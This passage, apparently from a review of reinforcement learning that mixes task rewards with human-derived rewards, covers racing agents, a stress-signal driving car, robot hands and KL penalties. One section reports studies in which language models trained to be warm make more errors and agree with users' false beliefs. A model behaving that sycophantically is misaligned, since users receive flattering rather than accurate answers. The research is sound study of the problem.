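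Dividing by a standard deviation that changes during training also changes the relative weight of the original rewards, even when w is fixed. Suppose w = 0.5 and the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the human reward's standard deviation is 0.1, its equivalent weight in a sum of the original rewards is 0.67. If that standard deviation falls to 0.01 as the agents become alike, the equivalent weight rises to 0.95. An agent can therefore face growing pressure to improve a reward that has almost no room left to improve. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) addresses this by adding a factor for how far each reward is already satisfied. GDPO is the special case in which that factor has no effect.

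Correlated rewards cause a different imbalance. If a designer normalises three rewards and two of them always agree, those two act as one reward with double weight. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* therefore accounts for correlations when it combines rewards. Correlation can't favour either side when there is only one task reward and one human reward, but it could if the human reward were itself a sum of several similar measures.

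One way to keep the meaning of w stable is to measure each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and keep those values fixed. When Ichihara and colleagues did this on their translation task, the model no longer sacrificed accuracy for readability. They conclude that using a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. But the statistics differed between collections of text, which they say can make learning unstable, so values measured in one setting may not suit another.

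Scaling by value estimates is older. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent to learn from a fixed set of recordings without straying too far from the recorded actions. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, maximises

λQ − (difference from the recorded action)²

Here Q is the estimated return from the agent's action. Actions lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference can't exceed 4, but Q can be any size, depending on the units of the reward. λ is therefore a constant α divided by the average absolute value of Q. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies both Q and this average by 100, so the balance stays the same.

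They used α = 2.5, which gives w = 1/(1 + 2.5), or 0.29, on the scaled terms. Values of 2 and 3 worked about equally well, but performance fell on some tasks at 1 and 4. For a different set of tasks, involving two robot hands, *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports better results with α = 0.2, or w = 0.83. The best weight therefore still depended on the task after scaling had removed the units.

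Dividing by the average return also has a weakness that the other methods mostly avoid. Adding a constant to the task reward changes how much it counts against imitation. Suppose two actions have estimated returns of 9 and 11. Dividing by their average leaves a difference of 0.2. If we add 1 to the reward at every step of an endless task with a discount factor of 0.99, both returns rise by 100, to 109 and 111, and the scaled difference falls to 0.018. The unscaled difference is still 2, but the agent has about one eleventh as much incentive to depart from the recordings.

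*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced PopArt, which subtracts a running mean from the returns that a network is learning to predict and divides the result by a running measure of their scale. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used it for agents that learn many tasks at once, and kept the scale between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 to prevent numerical problems. The comparison in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) uses limits of 0.001 and 1,000.

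*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested PopArt on the simple game Catch. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, a standard agent scored close to zero, while the same agent with PopArt scored 0.996. With rewards divided by 1,000, both agents played at about chance level, so PopArt helped only when rewards were scaled up. PopArt also can't correct an unbalanced blend if the network predicts only the combined return, because rescaling (1 − w)T + wH as a whole leaves the ratio between its two parts unchanged.

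## What does an agent learn when one reward is ignored?

At w = 0 or w = 1, the scaling problem disappears because only one reward counts. The agent can still score on the ignored reward. For example, a car trained only to match players' arousal may still pass checkpoints, although it gets no reward for them. In the two 2022 studies of *Solid Rally*, arousal-only agents scored anywhere from zero to most of the available points.

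Both studies shortened the race from three laps to two, worth eight points each, because many human players ran out of time. Each run of Go-Explore went through 500,000 iterations of 20 actions (25 in the second study). It picked a steering and pedal input every quarter of a second, at random but in the proportions people had used. The researchers did three runs of every set-up and saved the best route from each.

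### Copying four groups of drivers

Each agent in *Generative Personas* imitates one of the study's four groups of human players. At w = 0 the reward depends only on how closely the agent's score matches the group's average at each moment. If a group averages 8 points after 50 seconds, an agent with 12 points loses as much reward as an agent with 4. At w = 1 only the match with the group's arousal counts. The table gives final scores out of 16, with 95% confidence intervals.

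| Group | People | Agent, w = 0 | Agent, w = 0.5 | Agent, w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners (30 players) | 14.00 ± 0.94 | 13.33 ± 0.53 | 14.33 ± 0.53 | 4.33 ± 0.53 |
| Intermediates (19) | 16.00 ± 0.13 | 14.00 ± 0.00 | 14.67 ± 0.53 | 2.67 ± 4.27 |
| Advanced (32) | 16.00 ± 0.10 | 13.67 ± 1.92 | 13.67 ± 0.53 | 7.00 ± 6.06 |
| Experts (27) | 16.00 ± 0.10 | 15.00 ± 0.00 | 14.33 ± 0.53 | 11.00 ± 2.44 |

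At w = 0, the four agents had similar final scores but drove at different speeds. In order from the agent that copied beginners to the one that copied experts, they took 76, 52, 47 and 44 seconds over the first lap. The players they copied took 71, 53, 47 and 42 seconds. Barthet and colleagues also ran a search that maximised only its score. It collected all 16 points in every run but took 59 seconds over the first lap, 15 seconds longer than the agent that copied experts. The search had two minutes to collect its points and earned nothing extra for collecting them early, whereas a score trace records when each point was collected.

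Three of the w = 0 agents scored fewer than the 16 points collected by the people they were modelled on. Barthet and colleagues think that checkpoints are too far apart to guide the search between them, and that their method of choosing which moments to explore from did too little to favour efficient routes.

The intervals at w = 1 are wide because the runs differed greatly. Scores are whole numbers, so we can infer possible scores for each run from the means and intervals. The figures for the intermediates fit scores of 8, 0 and 0, which would mean that one car collected a lap's worth of checkpoints and the other two never reached the first. The figures for the advanced group fit either 13, 8 and 0 or 14, 6 and 1, so the mean of 7.00 doesn't describe a typical run well. With the experts' arousal as the target, every run seems to have scored at least 8.

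### The same pace, driven differently

Matching a score trace reproduced people's speed but not their driving style. The next table shows the share of time each driver spent off the road and the share spent crashing into a barrier or another car.

| Group | Off-road: people | w = 0 | w = 1 | Crashing: people | w = 0 | w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners | 24.9% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 4.8% | 14.8% | 21.5% |
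| Intermediates | 21.8% | 4.5% | 26.4% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Advanced | 13.4% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 7.1% | 15.9% | 19.9% |
| Experts | 11.1% | 2.6% | 13.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

At w = 0, the agents left the road about a quarter as often as the people they copied and crashed two to three times as often. Grass slows the car only slightly, so cutting a corner can be worthwhile, and people often did it. The agents found other routes with the same timing. Human experts were on average 307 units from the nearest visible opponent, while the agent copying their score averaged 42 units.

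None of this lowered the agents' reward. A score trace is one number that changes at most 16 times in a race, and any route that passes the checkpoints on schedule earns the full reward, even if it scrapes along a barrier. Adding arousal at w = 0.5 fixed neither problem. Barthet and colleagues suggest matching all 32 recorded features of play instead of the score alone.

Oddly, the arousal-only agents were closer than the w = 0 agents to people's off-road share in all four groups. Arousal may carry some information about driving style that the score lacks, since players reported higher arousal when off the road. But the intervals are wide (±11.9 percentage points for the beginners' agent), and most of these cars made little progress around the track. A car stuck on the grass near the start would also have a high off-road share. The resemblance is meaningful only for the expert agent, which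 drove at least one lap every time.

### Why did the experts' arousal lead to good driving?

An agent with no reward for driving well scored 11 of 16 points when it imitated experts' arousal and 4.33 when it imitated beginners'. Experts finish two laps within about 88 seconds, so the arousal trace the agent imitates is shorter. Barthet and colleagues think this shorter time limit pushed the search towards efficient routes, which kept it from getting stuck. The expert and advanced searches reached 80% of the possible game states, while the beginner and intermediate searches reached less than 60%.

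Neither reason is quite enough. The arousal reward is an average, so an agent earns no extra arousal reward for covering more ground before a deadline, and any pressure from the shorter trace must be indirect. Wide exploration partly just means driving far, because half of the 4,800 possible states are in the second lap, which a car can reach only by finishing the first. The advanced agents also explored as widely as the expert ones but still averaged 7 points.

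The exploration account explains the intermediates less well. Their searches reached 40% of the second-lap states, yet no saved route scored more than 8 points. So the archive held routes that went further round the track, but the arousal reward favoured routes that went less far and matched human arousal better.

The experts' arousal might also contain information about skilled driving. *Play with Emotion* similarly concludes that arousal can guide an agent only when the examples come from people who play well. The timing of the arousal could be one source of this guidance. Players reported higher arousal when the car was off the road or in mid-air, as it is on the track's loop, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.39. If the experts' average arousal peaks when they reach the loop, an agent has to reach the loop at about the same moment to match it.

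Averaging preserves a group's timetable only if its members keep to roughly the same one. Judging by the confidence intervals, first-lap times had a standard deviation of about 2 seconds among experts, 3 among advanced players, 6 among intermediates and 19 among beginners. Averaging would therefore blur the beginners' peaks together into a nearly flat target that many bad routes could match. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the broad order of the results.

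In the racetrack study, Barthet and colleagues found two groups of experts, one excited and one unexcited. Both groups drove well, but their arousal had opposite trends, so the overall trend of an arousal trace can't be a reliable sign of skill, although the timing of its peaks still could be.

Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Score the saved expert routes with the beginners' arousal reward. If they beat the beginners' own agent, its search failed to find good routes. If they lose, the beginners' target itself favours poor driving. This needs no new training.
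- Replace the experts' target with a constant 0.5 lasting 88 seconds. If the car still gets about 11 points, the shape of the experts' arousal contributed little.
- Shift the experts' trace by ten seconds. This keeps its length and general shape but spoils the timetable.
- Swap the sessions used for the arousal lookup, because the expert agent differed from the others in its lookup as well as its target.

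With three runs per set-up and an interval of ±6.06 for the advanced agent, any of these tests would also need many more runs.

### Maximising arousal and matching it

*Play with Emotion* keeps the expert group and varies the reward. It measures agreement between two traces with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2s_xy / [s_x² + s_y² + (m_x − m_y)²]

Here m_x and m_y are the two traces' means, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and s_xy is their covariance, which is positive when the traces tend to rise and fall together. The result is 1 for identical traces, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

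Suppose experts' arousal goes from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6. An agent that stays at 0.5 is never more than 0.1 away, but its CCC is 0 because it never moves. An agent at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 has four times the mean squared error but a CCC of 0.6. An agent at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 matches the experts' changes exactly but is 0.2 too high throughout, so its CCC is 0.25. Pandit and Schuller (2019) prove more generally in *The Many-to-Many Mapping* that a smaller mean squared error does not guarantee a higher CCC. This helps explain why random play in *Solid Rally* has a low CCC even though it stays close to the experts' arousal on average.

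All agents in the next table drove for 90 seconds. The last column is the share of time windows in which the agent's arousal fell inside the 95% confidence band around the experts' mean.

| Reward | Final score | Agreement with experts' score (CCC) | Mean arousal | Agreement with experts' arousal (CCC) | Inside the band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random play) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 23% |
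| Highest score | 12.33 ± 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 27% |
| Highest arousal | 3.00 ± 2.44 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Matching experts' arousal | 11.00 ± 2.44 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 67% |
| Matching, discounted where neighbours disagree | 9.33 ± 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 65% |
| Staying inside the band | 8.00 ± 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 77% |

The agent that maximised arousal changed direction abruptly when it was already on a good line, spent 60% of its time off the road, and did not finish a lap even in its best run. It found high-arousal moments even on the straight bridge. The agent that matched the experts stayed on the road through most of the first lap, took its turns well, and had high arousal only on the loop, where a person might expect it.

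Both agents used the same lookup and neither was rewarded for points, so the difference comes from the arousal target. An agent with a target near 0.5 gains nothing from the extra arousal of going off-road.

Each of the two modified rewards improved what it targeted. Discounting situations that players felt differently about lowered the average disagreement among neighbours from 0.14 to 0.12, a small gain, and the car made more mistakes on the way into the loop. The agent rewarded for staying inside the band was there most often, but its arousal followed the experts' less closely and it collected exactly one lap's worth of checkpoints in all three runs. It lost points mostly by driving slowly, at 25 units a second against 33 for the plain matching agent, and it was off the road half as much as that agent. Barthet and colleagues suspect that an all-or-nothing reward gives the search less guidance.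 The band agent's archive covered 60% of the possible states, against 82% for plain matching.

The score maximiser's 12.33 points are a fairer comparison for the arousal-matching agent than the full 16 in the persona study, where the score maximiser had two minutes. At its earlier pace of 59 seconds a lap, a car would pass about 12 checkpoints in 90 seconds. On this comparison, the agent lost few or no points by matching the experts' arousal, since the two intervals overlap. The arousal-matching search's archive held at least one route that outscored the score maximiser, but the search did not choose it as the final answer because another route matched arousal better.

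The second study probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the first. Both report 11.00 ± 2.44 for the agent that matches experts' arousal, with nearly the same speed and share of states explored, so they may describe the same runs. The agent's off-road figures differ (14% and 32%), but the score maximiser's differ in the same direction (10% and 34%), possibly because the papers measured off-road time differently.

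### What decides where the ignored reward ends up

At w = 1, the score depends on whether the situations that earn human-imitation reward also earn points, and on which of several nearly tied routes the search happens to keep.

Agents rewarded only for matching arousal scored 0.25 of the maximum in *Endless Runner* and between 0.17 and 0.69 in *Solid Rally*, depending on whose arousal they matched. Agents rewarded only for maximising arousal scored 0.19 with Go-Explore and zero in all three games of the *Affectively Framework*, where they stayed in exciting spots near the start.

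Ignoring the human reward has equally mixed effects. In *Endless Runner*, the score-only agent matched players' arousal slightly worse than random play did. In *Solid Rally*, the score maximiser's arousal agreement was 0.11, no better than chance. But the agents that copied a group's score over time matched that group's arousal better than random play did, even though they weren't rewarded for matching it. Timing may again be the reason, since a car that keeps pace with the experts reaches the loop when they did, while the score maximiser gets there late.

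Outside the arousal studies, *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) measured how task reward correlates with human similarity. The researchers ran up to seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and *Minecraft*, and reduced every screen to an 8 × 8 image. They defined human similarity as the number of distinct images that both the agent and people had seen, divided by the number that either had seen. If people saw 1,000 images, the agent saw 500 and they shared 300, the similarity would be 300/1,200, or 0.25.

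Across 26 pairings of agent and game, task reward had a correlation of 0.67 with human similarity. A measure of the variety in the agent's experience had a correlation of 0.89, so in these games wide exploration was a better sign of human-like play than a high score. Matusch and colleagues add that the link between task reward and human similarity was not strong in every game.

An agent sometimes does well on a reward it ignores. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with no game reward, only a reward for encountering things they failed to predict. Many did surprisingly well at the games because, in those environments, curiosity and the designers' rewards favored the same behavior. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared people with agents that each had a single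 objective. The agent with a reward tailored to the game did about as well as adults on the average share of achievements per episode, the measure most like its own reward. It also beat the curiosity-driven agents on most of the other measures, which its reward did not directly include.

A high correlation among existing agents is weak evidence about what happens when training ignores one reward. The comparison by Matusch and colleagues included random agents and agents that never did anything, and the inactive agents came last on every measure. Agents that do badly on everything raise the correlation. A designer needs to know how the task reward varies among the agents with the highest human reward. Their scores may differ widely, as they did when using the experts' arousal gave 11 points and using the intermediates' gave 2.67.

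## When does a reward based on human feelings help with the task itself?

In *Affectively Framework*, the *Solid Rally* agent trained at w = 0.5 outscored the agent trained on score alone. An agent that perfectly optimised score could not be outscored, so unless the gain was luck, the arousal reward helped the agent learn. Such a gain depends on the training method, the length of training and the human signal, and a better method might find the same policy from the score alone.

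### A stress signal for a simulated car

McDuff and Kapoor tried to produce such a gain. They asked two men and two women, all with at least seven years' driving experience, to spend about 20 minutes each looking for the exit of a simulated maze of walls and ramps. A sensor on one finger recorded each driver's pulse. When people are startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse in the finger weakens. In one recording, the pulse began to weaken before the driver hit a wall.

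The researchers rescaled pulse strength to between 0 and 1 and trained a neural network to predict it from the driver's view of the road. They used the prediction as the human reward, which was higher in calm places and lower near walls or in tight turns. A simulated car then learned to steer from camera images using a deep Q-network, which estimates the return from each available action.

The car had three tasks. In the first, the task reward was the car's current speed. In the second, the reward was the car's straight-line distance from its starting point. In the third, the car received 10 for reaching a goal and nothing on the way. In all three, a collision ended the episode with a penalty of 10.

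McDuff and Kapoor tried several weights and based each curve on ten training runs. On every task, the car learned faster with a blend than with either reward alone. They call w = 0.75 (λ = 0.25 in their notation) a good setting. With more weight on the human reward, the car soon learned to avoid crashes but hardly moved. With less weight on it, the car ended up better at the task but needed longer training, as one would expect if the human reward mainly speeds up learning.

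The human-imitation reward probably helps by giving frequent warnings before a rare event. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and crashes after 30 seconds. The collision penalty arrives once in 300 decisions, and the agent has to work out which of them caused the crash. If the predicted pulse starts falling two seconds before impact, 20 decisions come with a warning, and the first drop points to the turn that went wrong. The agent can also learn from narrowly missing a wall, because a near miss triggers a warning too.

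### How strong is the evidence?

The driving results are curves of task reward over training, and a rising curve may not show which behavior improved. On the goal task, a car that stands still earns 0 and a car that crashes earns −10. A human reward that only trained the car to stop would therefore raise its average task reward, even if the car never reached the goal.

The blend could discourage reaching the goal. At w = 0.75, reaching the goal earns 2.5 and one step in a calm place with a predicted pulse of 0.8 earns 0.6, so five calm steps earn more than the goal, ignoring discounting. If reaching the goal ended the episode, which McDuff and Kapoor don't specify, a perfect optimiser would avoid it. A blended reward that speeds up early learning can therefore also make the final objective worse.

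The nominal weight is also hard to interpret, because speed and distance were not rescaled to match the pulse. At w = 0.75, a car 20 units from its start would get 5 per step from the distance reward and at most 0.75 from the human reward. McDuff and Kapoor found that the best weight differed between tasks and attributed this to differences in the rewards.

The paper's test for statistical significance is also too lenient. It treats two results as different at the 5% level whenever their standard-error bars don't overlap, but if two equal bars barely miss overlapping, the p-value is about 0.16.

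All the reported driving results use the pulse model of one driver, whose pulse was the hardest of the four to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's typical error on new frames was 0.189, which was 0.150 better than random guessing. Random guessing is a weak standard, because if the guesses were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always answering 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. For the second driver, the same calculation gives 0.23, while the network's error was 0.10, so that network had clearly learned something. McDuff and Kapoor say that the other drivers' models gave similar driving results. Even a network with a large average error can rank a tight corner below an open road, and that may be enough to help the car drive.

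*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) found a similar pattern with another bodily signal. The human reward came from error-related potentials, which are brain responses that occur when a person notices a mistake, and the task reward was sparse. Feedback weights of 0.1 to 0.3 sped up learning, and the success rate peaked at 0.3. At weights of 0.4 and above, the agent still improved early on, but its performance later levelled off or fell, and its movements became too cautious.

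The paper suggests that high weights amplified the noise in the brain signals. Another explanation, based on the theory of switching weights, is that caution may be the best policy for the blended reward once the human reward has enough weight. Scoring every trained agent under every weight would help to distinguish these explanations. If the cautious agents have the highest totals at high weights, training worked and the objective caused the caution.

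### Speeding up learning without changing the goal

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards good behaviour. McDuff and Kapoor cite a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved that one form of shaping never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

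F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping adds the same total for every policy, and only the task reward affects how policies rank.

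A human reward added in the usual way has no such guarantee. Suppose a driver's predicted calmness goes from 0.8 to 0.3 and back to 0.8. With γ = 1, shaping gives −0.5 for entering the dangerous place and +0.5 for leaving it, for a total of zero. Staying in the calm place also gives zero. By contrast, the reward in the driving experiment gives 0.8 for every step in the calm place, so a car can keep collecting it by hardly moving.

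A designer could keep the drivers' warning signal and gain the guarantee by using the predicted pulse as the potential. The weight on the shaping term would then affect how the agent learns, but no weight would make a more timid policy best. However, the theorem does not cover learning speed, and a misleading potential can slow learning. Potential-based shaping is also no use to a designer who wants human-like behaviour for its own sake, since that designer wants the best policy to change.

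McDuff and Kapoor compared their human reward with what they call a shaping mechanism, which replaces the predicted pulse with 1 − e^(−d), where d is the distance to the wall. On the speed task at w = 0.75, the car trained on the pulse earned more task reward and had longer episodes than the car trained on distance. They think the network had picked up more than distance, such as the danger of turning at high speed.

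The comparison does show that the benefit wasn't only a bonus for staying alive, because both rewards are positive at every step and so add up to more over longer episodes. But the distance reward wasn't in the potential form, so it lacked the guarantee too. It also rises so quickly, reaching 0.95 at a distance of 3 units, that it hardly distinguishes a moderately safe position from a very safe one. A distance reward that rose more slowly might have done better.

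### Using arousal to decide where to explore

Keeping the human signal out of the reward also leaves the goal unchanged. In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet and colleagues had Go-Explore search for the highest score in *Solid Rally* and let arousal affect only which stored moments it explored from.

The ordinary version picked each cell in the archive with equal probability. In the first variant, the probability was proportional to how well the route to that cell matched the arousal of expert players. The second variant divided this weight by the square root of one plus the number of times the cell had already been picked, which steered the search towards neglected cells. Each version had three runs.

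| How the search picked cells | Final score, out of 16 | Share of possible states explored | Time off the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability | 12.33 ± 0.53 | 71.7% | 34% |
| Arousal match | 13.33 ± 0.53 | 73.0% | 28% |
| Arousal match, fewer repeats | 12.67 ± 0.53 | 72.4% | 26% |

The cars guided by arousal stayed on the road more without slowing down. Barthet and colleagues suggest that arousal is easier to predict off the road and in mid-air, where players consistently reported more of it. The search would then explore those sections more often and find better ways through the turns. They conclude that the results validate, within games, Damasio's hypothesis that emotion helps people make decisions.

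The evidence is too weak to support that. The means and intervals fit only whole-number scores of 12, 12 and 13 for equal probability and 13, 13 and 14 for the arousal match, so the total gain is three checkpoints across three races. If we split these six scores at random into two groups of three, the second group would do at least this well 15% of the time. The researchers also tested two variants, so there were two opportunities for a gain to appear by chance, and the second variant scored only one checkpoint more in total than the ordinary search.

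The arousal match may also have had little influence on the search. If most cells had a match between 0.6 and 0.9, the search would pick the best cell only one and a half times as often as the worst. A gain from such a weak preference would be surprising, though not impossible over 500,000 choices. More runs would help, and so would a control in which the search prefers difficult parts of the track without using arousal data. If the control did equally well, the benefit would come from practising the turns, and arousal data would be only one way to find them.

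The test also used a deterministic game and arousal data from experts only, so it doesn't show whether the method would work with ordinary players or unpredictable opponents.

### Letting the human weight fall

If the human reward is most useful early in training, the designer can start with a high weight and reduce it. McDuff and Kapoor tried w = 1/N on the speed task, where N is the episode number, so the weight is 1 in the first episode, 0.5 in the second and 0.1 in the tenth. Episodes were longer than with a fixed weight of 0.75, especially early on. The car had already learned not to crash when speed began to count for much. Since the human weight shrinks towards zero, the objective ends up almost identical to the task reward.

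A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how well the agent is doing. *UniBYD* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ties the weights to success instead. It trains robot hands with two, three or five fingers to handle objects, starting from recordings of human hands. The human reward is for matching movements, not feelings, but the problem is the same. Human examples help the robot at first, then hold it back because its hand has a different shape.

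Training starts with a weight of 1 on the imitation reward and 0 on the goal reward, a bonus for completing the whole task. The weights stay fixed for 150 rounds of training, or for 100 if the robot is already succeeding more than 80% of the time. After that, they depend on the success rate over the last 100 attempts.

| Recent success rate | Weight on imitation | Weight on the goal | Equivalent w |
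| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% or less | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| 70% or more | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.06 |

If the robot gets worse, the imitation weight goes back up, which a timetable would not allow.

One task shows why the robot needs to depart from the human example. People lifted a mug with three fingers through the handle, but the robot's fingers were too wide for three to fit. A system that kept to the human grip dropped the mug. The *UniBYD* hand learned to put two fingers through the handle and brace the mug with its little finger.

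On a representative task, the full system succeeded in 93.0% of trials. Removing the changing weights cut this to 75.4%, the largest drop from any of the three components the researchers removed in this test. In another test, starting the goal reward 50% earlier lowered success from 98.2% to 81.8%, and starting it 50% later lowered success to 86.5%.

Tian and colleagues also tracked training on a mug-pouring task. An imitation-led system improved quickly, then stalled at a success rate of about 0.4. An agent with no reward for matching the human hand improved more slowly and levelled off at about the same success rate. *UniBYD* passed both after half an hour and settled at around 0.8. The attempts of the agent without hand imitation were still getting longer when training ended, so it might have improved further with more time.

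These results support a falling weight, with two reservations. First, Tian and colleagues don't report which fixed weights they used when they removed the schedule, so a better fixed weight might have narrowed the gap. Second, the imitation reward is partly a task reward. For a five-fingered hand, its components total roughly 12 per step, and more than half of that is for moving the object as the person did. A trial counts as a success only if the object stays close to that path throughout.

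The low final weight is also misleading. At w = 0.06, perfect imitation would still earn about 2.4 per step, while success earns a single bonus of 60. Before discounting, 26 steps of perfect imitation are worth more than that bonus, and attempts at the pouring task lasted hundreds of steps. Tian and colleagues call imitation's remaining influence nearly negligible, which may be true of the hand's choice of grip but doesn't follow from the weights.

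### Warm language models make more mistakes

A driver who fears walls will try to avoid them, which the driving task also requires. In conversation, however, the reply that makes someone feel better may be less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five language models, including GPT-4o and several smaller open models that newer ones have since surpassed.

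In one study, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained language models to produce replies like these. The models' error rates rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after adjusting for model and test, was 7.4 points.

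The increase grew to 11.9 points when users also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. Agreeing with a user's mistaken view is called sycophancy. When users expressed deference or admiration towards the model, the increase was only 5.2 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals. Warm replies were shorter, but errors still increased by 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Asking a model to be warm, without training, had a weaker and less consistent effect. So warmth itself seems to be at least part of the cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

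This was supervised training on examples, with no reward and no mixing weight. It is closest to w = 1, since only the instruction to preserve content when rewriting encouraged accuracy. The result shows that accuracy can fall when training for warmth doesn't also target it, but not what a blend would do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and leave open whether this would preserve both.

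Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training for warmth also made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had tested how often their models refused harmful requests and found no such effect. To learn whether the problem was warmth itself or the way the examples were built, Cheung and Yang rewrote the user's side of the conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies. They report safer behaviour across four models. If warm examples usually show the model going along with a pleasant user, it may learn to agree as well as to be kind.

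Wang and colleagues did use a reward, but it came only from their simulated user's emotion score, so w = 1 here too. Their best model's score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on mathematics and from 70.4 to 68.6 on following instructions, but rose from 26.7 to 28.0 on coding. They conclude that training for empathy had little effect on general ability. But the tests they report would not detect an increase in mistakes during conversation. Most of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more of these mistakes even though they kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

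*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* reports a more encouraging result. It trains chatbots for jobs such as making bookings, with an emotion reward for each reply and a success reward for the whole conversation. Overall, the system completed more tasks and users rated the conversations more positively, though the effect on how accurately it conveyed information was mixed. Its behaviour changed mainly in how it repaired misunderstandings, asked for clarification and ended conversations.

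A reward based on human feelings can help when those feelings follow progress on the task. A customer who asked for a table for four and is offered one for two becomes annoyed immediately, long before the booking fails. Like the warning before a crash, the annoyance comes early and shows which reply was wrong. But someone with a false belief about medicine may be pleased when a chatbot agrees and annoyed when it corrects them, so a reward based on their feelings may reinforce the mistake.

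## What changes when the agent imitates human actions instead of feelings?

The *Solid Rally* agents could match people's scores or arousal and still drive in ways that people don't. A recording of people's steering and pedal inputs contains far more detail, so an agent that has to stay close to it has less room to drive strangely.

Researchers usually begin with behaviour cloning, which gives them a model of how likely a person is to take each action in each situation. They then stop training this model, called the anchor policy, and use a KL penalty to penalise the agent for departing from its predictions.

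### The penalty and its solution

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a) and the anchor gives it probability τ(a), the divergence is

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

where the sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. An agent that always takes an action with an anchor probability of 0.8 pays log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If the anchor probability is 0.2, it pays 1.61.

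Write Q(a) for the value of an action, meaning the return the agent can expect after taking it. The agent maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − β × KL(π‖τ)

where β is the penalty strength. This is the familiar weighted sum with −KL as the human reward and β = w/(1 − w), so β = 1 corresponds to w = 0.5.

The best probabilities have a simple form. Define

π\*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = β log[π\*(a)/τ(a)] + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the anchor probabilities cancel and leave

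β log Z − β × KL(π‖π\*)

The agent can't change the first term. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So the best policy is π\*, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the human probability times exp(value/β).

Suppose people take the first of two actions 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the actions have values of 0 and 1.

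| β | Equivalent w | Weight on first action | Weight on second action | Second action chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 × e = 0.54 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.2 × e² = 1.48 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.2 × e¹⁰ = 4,405 | 99.98% |

Adding the same constant to both values changes nothing, because it multiplies both weights by the same factor. Like w, β depends on the reward's scale, since multiplying the values by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

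### Why behaviour changes smoothly

With a plain weighted sum, the agent would switch abruptly from one action to the other at a certain weight. If the human reward for an action were just its popularity, 0.8 or 0.2, that weight would be 0.625.

The KL penalty gets steeper as the agent moves away from the anchor. Raising the second action's probability slightly above 20% adds almost no penalty, but the penalty added by each further increase grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%. The agent stops where raising the probability further would add more penalty than value, and a small change in β moves that point only slightly. At w = 0.625, the agent takes the second action 31% of the time.

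### Actions that people never take

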